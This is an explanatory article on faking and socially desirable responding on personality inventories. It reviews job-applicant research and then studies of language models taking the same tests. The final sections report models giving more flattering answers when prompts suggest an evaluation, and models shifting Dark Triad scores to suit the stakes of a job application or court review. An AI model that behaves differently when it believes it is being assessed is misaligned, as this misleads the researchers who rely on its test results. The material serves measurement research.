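# Faking, Coaching and Item Exposure on Personality Tests: What Research on Job Applicants Says about Testing Language Models

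## Personality tests and the problem of answering to look good

A personality inventory is a questionnaire made up of many short statements about a person, called items. The respondent rates how well each statement fits, and a scoring key turns the ratings into scores on one or more traits. Employers have given inventories to job applicants for decades, probably because, as *The "g" in Faking* notes, self-report questionnaires are cheap and easy to administer. Their obvious weakness is that the scores depend entirely on the applicants' own answers, and applicants who want the job have a reason to make those answers flattering. Researchers now give the same inventories to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to describe how they tend to behave. It is less clear whether the same weakness appears when a model is tested, and in what form.

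### From answers to a trait score

Most inventories measure the Big Five, which are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order, dependability and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and upset). Some inventories reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability. A typical example is the 50-item questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of items. The questionnaire has ten items for each trait and uses what psychologists call the rating format, in which respondents rate each item separately, here from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

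Agreeing with a forward-keyed item such as "Am always prepared" raises the conscientiousness score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item such as "Leave my belongings around" lowers it. Under the IPIP scoring rule, a forward-keyed answer keeps its number, a reverse-keyed answer is reversed (1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4), and the trait score is the sum of these values. The questionnaire mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items from all five traits so that respondents have to read each statement instead of repeating one answer throughout.

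The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a very short test. Gosling et al. (2003) built the Ten-Item Personality Inventory with one item for each end of each trait, rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). On a seven-point scale, reversing an answer means subtracting it from 8, and the trait score is the average of the two values. Here is an invented respondent who answers the two conscientiousness items once honestly and once with an eye to getting hired:

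| Item | Keying | Honest answer | Value | Flattering answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable, self-disciplined | forward | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Disorganized, careless | reverse | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Conscientiousness score | | | 4.5 | | 6.0 |

The flattering answers gain 1.5 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how widely people's scores normally spread, and for this reason psychologists usually report an effect size, d:

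d = (average score in one condition − average score in the other) / standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures the typical distance of individual scores from the average. The two-item conscientiousness score had a standard deviation of 1.57 among the people who took this inventory for *Cognitive Processes and Personality Traits Underlying Four Phenotypes of Susceptibility to (Mis)Information*. If the scores of a whole group of applicants shifted as the invented respondent's did, d would be 1.5 / 1.57, or about 0.96 standard deviations. Comparing tests by points alone would be misleading, because one point is 0.64 standard deviations on this scale but about 1.6 on the five-point IPIP conscientiousness scale. The second figure is based on the standard deviation of 0.63 that *The Impact of Our Personality on Others* reports for 96 people who answered a Lithuanian translation.

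Real shifts can be much smaller than the invented one. *An Item-Level Analysis for Detecting Faking on Personality Tests* compared the same people's answers to a conscientiousness scale in two sessions, one with instructions to be honest and one with instructions to fake. The average rose from 2.33 in the honest session to 2.45 in the faking session, with standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.51, which gives a d of 0.24. Their neuroticism scores fell (d = −0.13), as one would expect, because low neuroticism looks better.

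When the same respondents answer twice, a second version of the statistic, written d_z, divides the average change by the standard deviation of the individual *changes* instead of the scores. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) uses d_z for language models and flips the sign for neuroticism so that a positive value always means a move toward the approved end. In the faking experiment above, the two versions nearly agree, since 0.12 / 0.44 gives 0.27. But if all respondents move by almost the same amount, the divisor shrinks and d_z becomes very large even when the shift in points is modest. A d_z from a set of similar machine respondents is therefore not directly comparable with a d from a varied group of people.

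### Why the score depends on honest answers

Employers use personality inventories to predict an outcome, usually job performance. Criterion validity is the correlation between test scores and such an outcome. Conscientiousness has the best record as a predictor. According to *Testing personality in student selection*, it predicts both success at work across occupations and academic achievement.

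Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, use the example of a firm hiring wedding consultants to show why personality tests depend on honest answers. The work involves schedules, invitations, menus and budgets, so conscientious people should do it well, and ranking applicants by their conscientiousness scores should help the firm choose. But if an applicant who would honestly score 4.5 exaggerates by 1.5 points, they will rank above a more conscientious applicant who honestly scores 5.5. If both exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. Faking distorts the ranking mainly because people fake to different degrees, for reasons that may have little to do with conscientiousness, such as ambition or quickness in working out what the employer wants.

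Some psychologists don't accept that this is damage. They hold that presenting oneself well is a social skill, and that an applicant who can't do it on a questionnaire may not be able to do it with customers either. Tett and Simonet reply that a correlation with job performance is not enough, because a conscientiousness score should reflect conscientiousness. If it reflects skill at faking instead, the employer has misread it even when the prediction is correct. Their reply seems stronger wherever the user of a test wants a description of the respondent and not just a forecast.

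Job applicants have a clear motive to answer dishonestly. The IPIP instructions tell respondents to describe themselves as they honestly see themselves, and state that their answers will be kept in absolute confidence. A research volunteer has little to gain by ignoring this, but an applicant knows that the employer will read the result and may reject people because of it. On average, applicants score higher on valued traits than people already in the job, though Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, conclude that applicants' scores still have some useful predictive power.

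### Faking, social desirability and response bias

Three kinds of distortion are easy to confuse, partly because each can push a score in the same direction.

Faking good means deliberately answering so as to look better than honest answers would allow. Tett and Simonet, drawing on work by Griffith and colleagues, describe several forms. Respondents may state the opposite of what they believe, polish the truth a little, or project the reputation they intend to keep up at work. In another form, called reactive responding, applicants pick whatever answer the organisation seems to want without consulting a self-image. This last form is the easiest to imagine in a language model because it requires no beliefs about oneself. But Tett and Simonet count it as faking only because the applicant chooses to disregard the purpose of the test, and it is hard to establish that a machine has made such a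 choice.

Socially desirable responding is broader than faking. It includes any shift in answers toward what people approve of, whether or not the respondent intends it. People who sincerely believe their habits are better than they are deceive themselves rather than the employer, but their scores still rise.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, define a directional response bias as a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of what the item is about. This bias has nothing to do with approval. The best-known human case is acquiescence, or yea-saying. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in human surveys.

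On the two conscientiousness items, a faker might answer 6 to "dependable, self-disciplined" and 2 to "disorganized, careless", for a score of 6. A self-deceiver might give the same answers. Because the answers alone can't distinguish a faker from a self-deceiver, researchers who study faking usually vary the instructions or the stakes and compare the results. A yea-sayer would answer 6 to both items. The second answer reverses to 2, so the score is 4, the midpoint of the scale. Balanced keying cancels the bias and also exposes it, because the two answers contradict each other.

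Without the reverse-keyed item, the yea-sayer would also have scored 6 and looked like a faker or an excellent employee. Gosling et al. likewise note that single-item measures cannot control for acquiescence. A partly balanced scale gives some protection. Six of the ten IPIP conscientiousness items are forward-keyed and four are reverse-keyed, so a respondent who marks "very accurate" throughout scores 34, a little above the midpoint of 30 and far below the maximum of 50. Meyer and colleagues have turned the contrast between forward- and reverse-keyed items into a formula that separates trait from bias in language models.

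### What could help a respondent score well

Wanting a high score is not the same as knowing how to get one. Four things could supply the knowledge.

Item transparency is how easily someone who has never seen an item can tell what it measures and which answer looks good. "Shirk my duties", from the IPIP questionnaire, is very transparent. "Don't like to draw attention to myself" is less so, because an applicant might agree with it to seem modest, and that answer would lower their extraversion score.

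Coaching is advice or information from someone else about how to answer. Many faking experiments deliberately leave it out. In *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, participants assigned to fake high scores imagined that they had just received a very attractive job offer after a year of unemployment, but the researchers gave them no strategies. The paper calls this naive faking. To study coaching, researchers add strategies and look for a difference in the results.

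Having taken the test before may also help. The resulting change in score is called a practice effect, and it can occur because the respondent remembers the items or has had time to reconsider an answer that seemed to go badly. Finally, item exposure is access before the test to the items, the scoring key or material about them. Unlike transparency, it depends on the respondent's history rather than the item's wording, so someone who has read the key can easily answer an item that would puzzle others. These categories can overlap, as when a coach hands over a leaked questionnaire.

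### How a language model takes an inventory

To give a language model a personality test, a researcher writes a prompt, the text to which the model responds, and obtains a rating from the model's output. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from an opening, a test item and a list of permitted answers. The opening could contain a few sentences of biography, with details such as a taste for mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter, and an instruction to respond in a way that matched. The researchers recorded the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Other researchers have let the model write a number.

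Researchers also decide how many items the model sees together. Serapio-García and colleagues presented every item separately, so that no answer could influence the next. Meyer and colleagues also used a fresh chat for each item in their main condition. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied the number from 1 to 20 items per prompt and started a new session for each batch. Presenting items separately differs considerably from human testing, because a person filling in a questionnaire remembers the previous page and knows what kind of document it is, while a model given one statement in an empty chat has only that statement and the instructions to go on.

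The studies also differ in whether they give the model a character, or persona, to play. Meyer and colleagues assigned no persona and treated each of 56 models as one respondent. Okada and colleagues wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had every model answer as each of them. This choice changes what counts as an honest answer. With a persona, an honest answer is one that fits the description, and the researchers can check it because they wrote the description. Without one, they have no independent record of what the model is "really" like, so they can only compare its answers across conditions or with its behaviour elsewhere.

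Repetition also matters, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Meyer and colleagues removed this randomness by setting temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Salecha and colleagues ran 30 trials and tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the prompts, using 1,250 combinations of biography and wording for each model. The spread of scores therefore means something different in each study. It reflects differences between models in Meyer's, differences between invented characters or wordings in Serapio-García's, and chance in Salecha's. Salecha and colleagues avoid part of this problem by expressing shifts in standard deviations from human samples.

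Criterion validity also means something different for language models. Serapio-García and colleagues tested it by correlating a model's Big Five scores with its answers to 11 other psychological tests. This is weaker evidence than a supervisor's rating of an employee, because a habit of answering in a certain way could affect all the questionnaires and produce a correlation by itself. They also examined social media posts that the models wrote.

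A model's training data may already include the inventory that a researcher gives it. The IPIP publishes its items and scoring keys on a public website, and pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, can include web pages. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, found signs of such exposure in models from several developers.

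### Job applicants as a comparison

Research on job applicants is a natural guide to testing language models. Applicants and models often take the same tests. Meyer and colleagues, for example, gave their models a 300-item IPIP inventory that 20,993 people had already answered. Applicants, like models under evaluation, respond to someone who will judge the result. Psychologists have also had decades to study separately the influences that combine in a single test session, such as motive, advice, practice and prior knowledge of the items.

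Unlike an applicant, a model has no job to win. Okada and colleagues point instead to the training that makes most models helpful and inoffensive, which could favour approved answers without any such motive. A finding about people therefore cannot be assumed to hold for models. For each finding, we need to know whether the mechanism that produces the effect in people exists in a model, and whether anyone has measured the effect in one. A model could show the same effect for a different reason. For example, a person who retakes a test may remember the first attempt, but a model that starts again in an empty chat does not, unless the researcher puts the earlier answers into the prompt. If the model's score changed without them, the cause would have to be something other than practice.

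## How much job applicants fake, and what it costs

Researchers measure faking by comparing answers from two situations, because applicants' scores alone don't show how they would have answered honestly. Some researchers ask volunteers to answer honestly and then again as if they wanted to impress an employer. Others compare real applicants' scores with those of people who have nothing to gain, usually incumbents, who already do the job. A few have tested the same people twice, once as applicants and once when nothing depended on the result.

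### What people can do and what applicants do

Volunteers told to fake a personality test deceive nobody, risk nothing, and all have the same goal. The rise in their scores shows how much people can fake, but not how much job applicants choose to, because some applicants dislike lying, fear that someone will check, or don't want the job very much. The same limit applies when a researcher tells a language model to fake.

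Most of the numbers come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) reports that a 1995 meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin found that instructions to fake can raise scores by nearly half a standard deviation. Viswesvaran and Ones published another comparison of instructions to fake good and instructions to answer honestly in 1999.

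Real applicants seem to fake less. In *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006) pooled 33 studies comparing applicants with non-applicants and found smaller differences than Viswesvaran and Ones had reported. Applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (d = 0.45) and emotional stability (0.44), but only slightly higher on openness (0.13) and extraversion (0.11). For some jobs, such as sales, the order of the traits by size of difference changed substantially. Birkeland and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants distort the traits they think matter for the job, which requires more thought than choosing the most flattering answer to every question. Direct measures of the Big Five also produced substantially larger differences than indirect ones.

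Individual workplaces can differ widely from these averages. Rosse and colleagues tested 197 applicants for mostly seasonal jobs, such as housekeeper and front desk clerk, at a property management firm in a Colorado ski resort. They compared the applicants with 73 current employees, who had been assured that management would not see individual answers. On the narrower scales that make up each trait, the applicants looked better by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. They scored significantly higher on every scale except excitement-seeking, perhaps because a taste for risk does little to help someone get hired as a housekeeper.

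This kind of comparison can mislead because the applicants and staff are different people, and the applicants may really have been calmer and more agreeable. Rosse and colleagues think this unlikely, since the firm had hired similar people from the same labour market for years. They expected staff to be at least as conscientious as applicants, in which case the comparison would understate the faking.

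Testing the same people twice avoids the problem. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, found 20 studies in which people took an inventory both as real applicants and in a low-stakes setting. They scored moderately higher as applicants. Scores rose by 0.59 standard deviations for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion, according to *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?*, a summary by the test developer ITB Academic Tests. The extraversion figure is four times the one from Birkeland and colleagues, so comparisons between groups may have missed a good deal of faking. But results varied widely across the 20 studies. The range expected to contain 80% of true effects was between 0.75 and 1.80 standard deviations wide, depending on the trait, so the average is a poor guide to any particular employer's applicants.

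Some of the disagreement comes from the order of the two tests. Hu and Connelly found a larger effect when people applied first and took the low-stakes test afterwards, perhaps because people feel less need to repeat a flattering answer than an honest one. Studies that retest only the people the employer hired may also find a larger effect for a statistical reason. Employers choose high scorers, some of whom scored high partly by luck, so the scores of those hired would tend to fall on a second test even if nobody had faked.

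### How many applicants fake

An average increase of half a standard deviation could come from everyone exaggerating a little or from a minority exaggerating a lot. To find out which, Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, asked people who had applied for a job to take the same test again, this time honestly. Scores vary from one occasion to the next, so the researchers counted an applicant's score as raised only if it exceeded the honest score by more than a margin for measurement error, set by a confidence interval. Between 30 and 50% of the applicants had raised their scores, depending on the interval used.

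A survey method that doesn't rely on test scores gives a similar figure. In the randomised response technique, chance determines whether respondents answer a sensitive question truthfully or give a fixed reply, so no single answer is an admission, but researchers can still calculate the rate for the whole group. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (2024) reports that König and colleagues used this technique to estimate that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their positive attributes. The survey covered applications in general, while Griffith and colleagues examined one inventory, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Both suggest that a large minority of applicants fake, perhaps half.

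### Who fakes

Most theories of faking explain the differences between applicants by motive and ability. Psychologists have tested the effect of motive by offering a real job. They first paid about 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money, to take an ability test and a personality inventory for research. Three months later they invited 398 of them to apply for a task that paid $12 for half an hour, roughly twelve times the site's median rate. The invitation said that the selectors were looking for perfectionism. The 201 who applied took the inventory again, with no hint that the two tests were connected, and all of them then got the job. Among the 189 whose data the researchers could use, perfectionism rose by a d_z of 0.50 and diligence by 0.32, while the other 22 scales rose by an average of only 0.08. Like the sales applicants, they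 mainly raised the scores that seemed relevant.

The researchers then asked which motives went with larger increases. They used expectancy theory, which says that people act when they want a reward (valence), think the action will bring it (instrumentality) and think they can do it (expectancy). How much the applicants wanted the job correlated 0.37 with faking. The belief that a good score would help them get it correlated 0.16, and confidence in producing a good score 0.15. When the researchers analyzed all the motives together, only wanting the job still predicted faking. Nearly all the applicants wanted the job, with an average rating of 4.56 out of 5, so the correlation might be higher among applicants who differ more in how much they want it.

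Applicants who expected more of their rivals to fake did not fake more themselves (r = −0.03). People who had scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait that includes sincerity and modesty, faked slightly more (r = 0.21), and modesty accounted for most of this. Perhaps modest people undersell themselves when nothing is at stake and stop when they apply for a job, in which case some of the increase in their scores would not be faking.

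The main evidence on whether cognitive ability helps applicants fake is *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores in selection situations* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 115 samples with 46,265 participants. Few of the original researchers had correlated ability with faking directly, so Schilling and colleagues used an indirect argument. Clever people are not noticeably more conscientious than others when nothing is at stake, so if they score as more conscientious when they apply for a job, they have probably been better at finding the answers employers want. The table gives the correlations between cognitive ability and each trait score, corrected for measurement error and for the limited range of ability in some samples.

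| Trait score | No selection | Real applicants | Laboratory applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.001 | 0.084 | 0.249 |
| Emotional stability | 0.041 | 0.153 | 0.212 |
| Extraversion | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.192 |
| Agreeableness | 0.055 | 0.078 | 0.161 |
| Openness | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.350 |

The correlations are highest in the laboratory, where participants imagined applying for a job or followed instructions to fake. Schilling and colleagues had predicted this. An instruction gives everyone much the same motive, so the remaining differences in faking mostly reflect skill. Real applicants also differ in how much they care, which makes the effect of ability harder to detect. Among them, ability and conscientiousness scores correlate at 0.084, which is too small to matter much to an employer because ability accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those scores. The Mechanical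 Turk experiment, which measured faking directly, also found only a weak relationship, which was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for gender.

A language model that can explain what a questionnaire item measures can presumably find the approved answer, although it has no job to win.

### Ten applicants and two jobs

Because only some applicants fake, and to different degrees, faking can greatly change who gets hired even when it changes the average score only modestly. In this invented example, ten people apply for two jobs, and the employer hires the two with the highest conscientiousness scores on a scale from 1 to 7. Eight answer honestly, and the other two, E and G, exaggerate.

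| Applicant | Honest score | Submitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| D | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| E | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| F | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| G | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| H | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| I | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| J | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.35 |

The average rises by only 0.35 points. The honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.75, so d is 0.47, about what Birkeland and colleagues found for conscientiousness. But the employer now hires E and G instead of A and B. Their honest scores average 4.75, which is below the average of the whole pool, so the employer would probably have done better by hiring at random.

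If all ten had exaggerated equally, A and B would have stayed at the top, but in practice even equal exaggeration would do some harm. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* points out that a rating scale has a maximum, so applicants who are already near it can't raise their scores much. Exaggerated scores bunch together near the maximum, and the employer can no longer tell good candidates from very good ones.

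Both hiring decisions in the example changed even though the honest and submitted scores still correlate at 0.63, a figure that on its own could suggest the test had worked fairly well. Instructed faking can change the rank order even more. *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022) reports that some experiments have produced correlations below 0.50 between honest and faked scores, though real applicants seem to change rank less.

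Rosse and colleagues looked for the same pattern at the ski resort. They had also included a scale intended to detect deliberate distortion, and they called an applicant's score on it extreme if it was at least three standard deviations above the incumbents' average. Of the 162 applicants with complete data, 21 (13%) had extreme scores. The researchers then ranked all 162 by conscientiousness. If the firm hired the top half, 23% of the new employees would have extreme distortion scores. If it hired the top fifth, 44% would, and if it hired only the top 5%, seven of the eight new employees would.

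The last figure is probably too high as an estimate of how many were faking. Among the incumbents, who had little reason to fake, distortion scores also correlated with some of the conscientiousness scales, by as much as 0.41. Some very conscientious people may therefore score high on the distortion scale even when they answer honestly, and any ranking by conscientiousness would put them at the top. Griffith and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each applicant's two scores on the same test. They too found changes in rank order large enough to affect who would be hired.

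### Do fakers make worse employees?

A changed ranking would not matter to the employer if the applicants who rose by faking were good at the job, and some of them may be. Tett and Simonet, who think faking does harm, describe research on the ability to identify criteria, which is skill at working out what an assessor is looking for. People with more of this skill tend to get better job performance ratings as well as more job offers. In one study they cite, by Ingold and colleagues, people who faked more on a personality test also received higher ratings from their supervisors.

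A 1998 study by Tull linked faking to better sales performance, but in 2020 Watts and colleagues found no relationship between impression management and retail sales. Peterson and colleagues found that people who faked on a conscientiousness scale reported more counterproductive behaviour at work. Tett and Simonet add that people with the least of a trait have the most room to exaggerate it. An employer who hires the biggest fakers on conscientiousness may therefore hire some of the least conscientious applicants.

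The Mechanical Turk experiment found weak evidence that faked scores can predict job performance. The job was to find errors in transcribed ID numbers, so the researchers could count mistakes instead of relying on a supervisor's opinion. They classed 51 of the 189 workers as fakers because their scores had risen by more than measurement error would explain. Among these 51, people with higher perfectionism scores in the application missed fewer errors (r = −0.34). Among the other 138, the correlations were close to zero. However, the test did not predict performance in the whole group, most people made very few mistakes, and a correlation from 51 people is imprecise.

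In an influential 1996 meta-analysis, which Rosse and colleagues discuss, Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss argued that socially desirable responding neither helps nor harms prediction to any important degree. Scores on social desirability scales had practically no correlation with job performance (0.01) or counterproductive behaviour (−0.03), and the only noticeable correlation was with performance in training (0.19). If socially desirable responding had been hiding the true link between personality and performance, removing its effect statistically should have strengthened the link, but several studies found no significant improvement.

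Rosse and colleagues raise two objections. First, many of the scales in that research measure both deliberate faking and sincere self-flattery, and the self-flattery may be part of a person's personality rather than an error to remove. Second, a correlation summarises the whole range of applicants, but the employer hires only from the top. If extreme faking is concentrated there, the test could predict almost nothing about the people who get jobs while the overall correlation hardly changes. They also use one of the findings to argue against the idea that faking is a useful skill, since desirability scores were unrelated to job performance, which such a skill should improve.

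More recent meta-analyses compare how well personality scores predict performance when people have a reason to fake and when they don't, without using social desirability scales. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (2025), found 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples. In 55 pairs the motivated group was told to fake or to respond as applicants, and in 25 it consisted of real applicants. Across the Big Five, motivated scores kept between 64 and 72% of the validity of honest ones. A trait that correlated 0.20 with performance under honest conditions would correlate about 0.13 or 0.14 when people had something to gain. The losses were largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability, also the traits that applicants inflate most in the data from Birkeland and colleagues. Validity also fell among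 real applicants, so the loss is not just an effect of exaggerated laboratory instructions.

This is close to what we would expect from the invented example. If E's and G's exaggeration were unrelated to their job performance, the submitted scores would keep 63% of the honest scores' validity.

Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (2025), found a steeper fall in validity in matched samples, from 0.27 when stakes were low to 0.12 when they were high. They also compared unmatched samples, 20 low-stakes and 215 high-stakes, and found a much smaller gap. Watrin and colleagues had earlier compared incumbents and applicants on conscientiousness alone, using only supervisors' ratings of overall performance.

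| Comparison | Validity with low stakes | Validity with high stakes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loy and colleagues, matched | 0.27 | 0.12 | 44% |
| Loy and colleagues, unmatched | 0.17 | 0.13 | 76% |
| Watrin and colleagues, conscientiousness | 0.18 | 0.14 | 78% |

Watrin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in validity between applicants and incumbents, but they had only ten applicant samples against 92 incumbent samples. Only about 12% of the studies they reviewed had tested real applicants and measured their performance later, which is the situation employers face. They concluded that it was still unclear whether conscientiousness scores keep their validity when applicants fake. The two 2025 meta-analyses largely answer that question by showing that validity falls. The view that desirability makes no difference now looks wrong, at least as a general rule.

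The estimates differ mainly in how well the tests predict job performance when little is at stake. The estimates for applicants are close, with correlations between test scores and performance of 0.12 to 0.14. Employers who check a test by comparing their current staff's scores with performance ratings will therefore probably overestimate how well it works for applicants. Loy and colleagues advise treating such evidence as provisional until there are results from real applicants.

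### What a correlation of 0.12 is worth

Speer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that personality tests generally remain useful when people are motivated to fake. A rough calculation gives the size of the benefit. If scores are normally distributed, the top fifth of scorers average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If performance also rises in a straight line with scores, people hired from the top fifth will, on average, outperform the average applicant by 1.4 times the test's validity, measured in standard deviations of performance. That gain is 0.38 with a validity of 0.27, and 0.17 with a validity of 0.12. The smaller gain could still cover the cost of a cheap questionnaire for a company that hires thousands of people, but a test that weak makes choosing a single person little better than guesswork. The calculation also assumes that high scores are as informative as middling ones,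 which Rosse and colleagues doubt.

An employer who also gives an ability test may gain even less from a personality test. Correlations from Schilling and colleagues show that when applicants fake, their conscientiousness scores come to partly reflect cognitive ability, which the ability test already measures. Tett and Simonet cite a 2021 study by Davison and colleagues in which conscientiousness scores added less to predictions based on ability when respondents faked.

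Faking also makes scores harder to interpret. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) describes how it inflates the correlations between items and between scales. Applicants who improve every answer that looks relevant seem more organised, calmer and friendlier at once, so scores on scales meant to measure separate traits rise and fall together. The effect of faking on reliability, the consistency of a measurement, is less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* reports that faking lowers it, while Tett and Simonet warn that faking can make the items of a scale look more consistent than the trait alone would. Both could be true if applicants fake consistently within one sitting but not between sittings.

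## Whether language models fake

Researchers can compare a language model's answers in two situations, as they do with job applicants. An experiment resembles real job applications more closely if the prompt never asks for flattering answers and only the situation changes, because a model that fakes on request has only followed an instruction.

### One item or twenty

Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 100-item IPIP inventory, varying only the number of items in each prompt, from one to 20, and compared its average scores on the five-point scale.

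| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift toward the approved end, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The shift in conscientiousness is more than twice the 0.59 standard deviations that Hu and Connelly found in real applicants.

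Most other models shifted less. When the number of items per prompt rose from 1 to 10, the average shift was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.37 for text-davinci-002, 0.36 for PaLM 2, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.18 for Llama 2. Among models from the same developer, the newer or larger ones shifted more. Newer models have since replaced all eight, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the trend continued.

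Changing the order of the items, paraphrasing them and varying the temperature made little difference. Salecha and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was simply agreeing more when it saw more items, which is a form of yea-saying. They rewrote the inventory so that every item was forward-keyed, and again so that every item was reverse-keyed, using negations. For every trait except neuroticism, yea-saying would raise scores on the first version and lower them on the second. Scores moved toward the approved end on both, by an average of 0.76 points on the first and 0.37 on the second, so yea-saying can't be the whole explanation.

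It doesn't explain the gap between the two versions very well either. If it did, scores on the original inventory, which mixes both kinds of item, should shift by an amount between the other two. Instead they shifted the most, by 0.82 points. The negations themselves may be responsible, since Meyer and colleagues note that language models handle negation unreliably.

Showing a model many items together also gives it a longer prompt and more context. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) used a similar design with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four models that OpenAI has since superseded (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1) answered as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 comparisons, their answers were significantly more desirable when all the items appeared together. O'Malley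 suggests that the models may have recognised that they were being evaluated. O'Malley also suggests that the longer prompt may have led them to write in a more clinical style, or that a mixture of positive and negative items may have pulled their answers toward the middle of the scale.

The scores also give reason to doubt that the answers to isolated items are the honest ones. When the items appeared one at a time, all four models described a person with moderate to severe anxiety and depression. GPT-4o's anxiety score was 13.0 out of 21, compared with a general population average of about 3. It fell to 7.6 when all the items appeared together. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, presenting the items together brought the model's score closer to the published population average. O'Malley warns against testing this difference statistically, because the prompt didn't say what sort of person to imagine.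 Still, it would be odd for honest answers to describe a random member of the public as seriously unwell.

Prompt length is probably not the main cause of the shift toward desirable answers. When Salecha and colleagues told models that they were completing a Big Five personality survey, the answers became more desirable even with a single item in the prompt. For GPT-4, the effect was about as large as when five items were shown at once. The models may have been responding to the prospect of being judged, or they may have been producing the kind of answers that people usually give on such surveys.

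### Job applications and court cases

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) came closer to giving models an applicant's motive. It tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5. The test measured the Dark Triad, three traits that most people disapprove of: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for long-term gain), narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsivity). It had about 1,000 items for each trait. Each item described an everyday situation and offered four responses, two typical of the trait and two not. The score was the percentage of trait-typical choices.

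The baseline prompt stated that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other prompts described an assessment and what depended on it, but contained no instructions on how to answer.

| Situation in the prompt | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to work at a psychological treatment centre | Lower in most models | Lower in all seven |
| Court review of readiness for release | Smaller falls, with a few scores unchanged or slightly higher | Mostly small falls, but rises in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 |
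| Applying to lead a restructuring that will hurt employees | Higher in most models | Mixed |
| Forensic evaluation that could lead to treatment instead of punishment | Mixed | Mixed |

Some psychopathy scores barely fell because they were already close to zero at baseline. Mistral Large 3's score, which started relatively high, fell substantially in both situations that favoured a good impression.

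A change in the overall percentage can hide movement in both directions, so Popa and colleagues also measured how consistently the individual answers moved. Their index simplifies to

Q = (rises − falls) / (rises + falls + 1)

where a rise is an item on which the model switched from a low-trait answer to a high-trait one. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers 100 fall and none rise. The score drops by 10 percentage points and Q is −0.99, close to its minimum of −1. If 150 fall and 50 rise, the score also drops by 10 points, but Q is only −0.50. Across the seven models, Machiavellianism and narcissism shifted more consistently than psychopathy.

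For the restructuring job, the models moved toward answers that people usually disapprove of, which a general tendency to give answers people approve of would not produce. Birkeland and colleagues found something similar in human applicants, who seem to distort the traits they think matter for the particular job.

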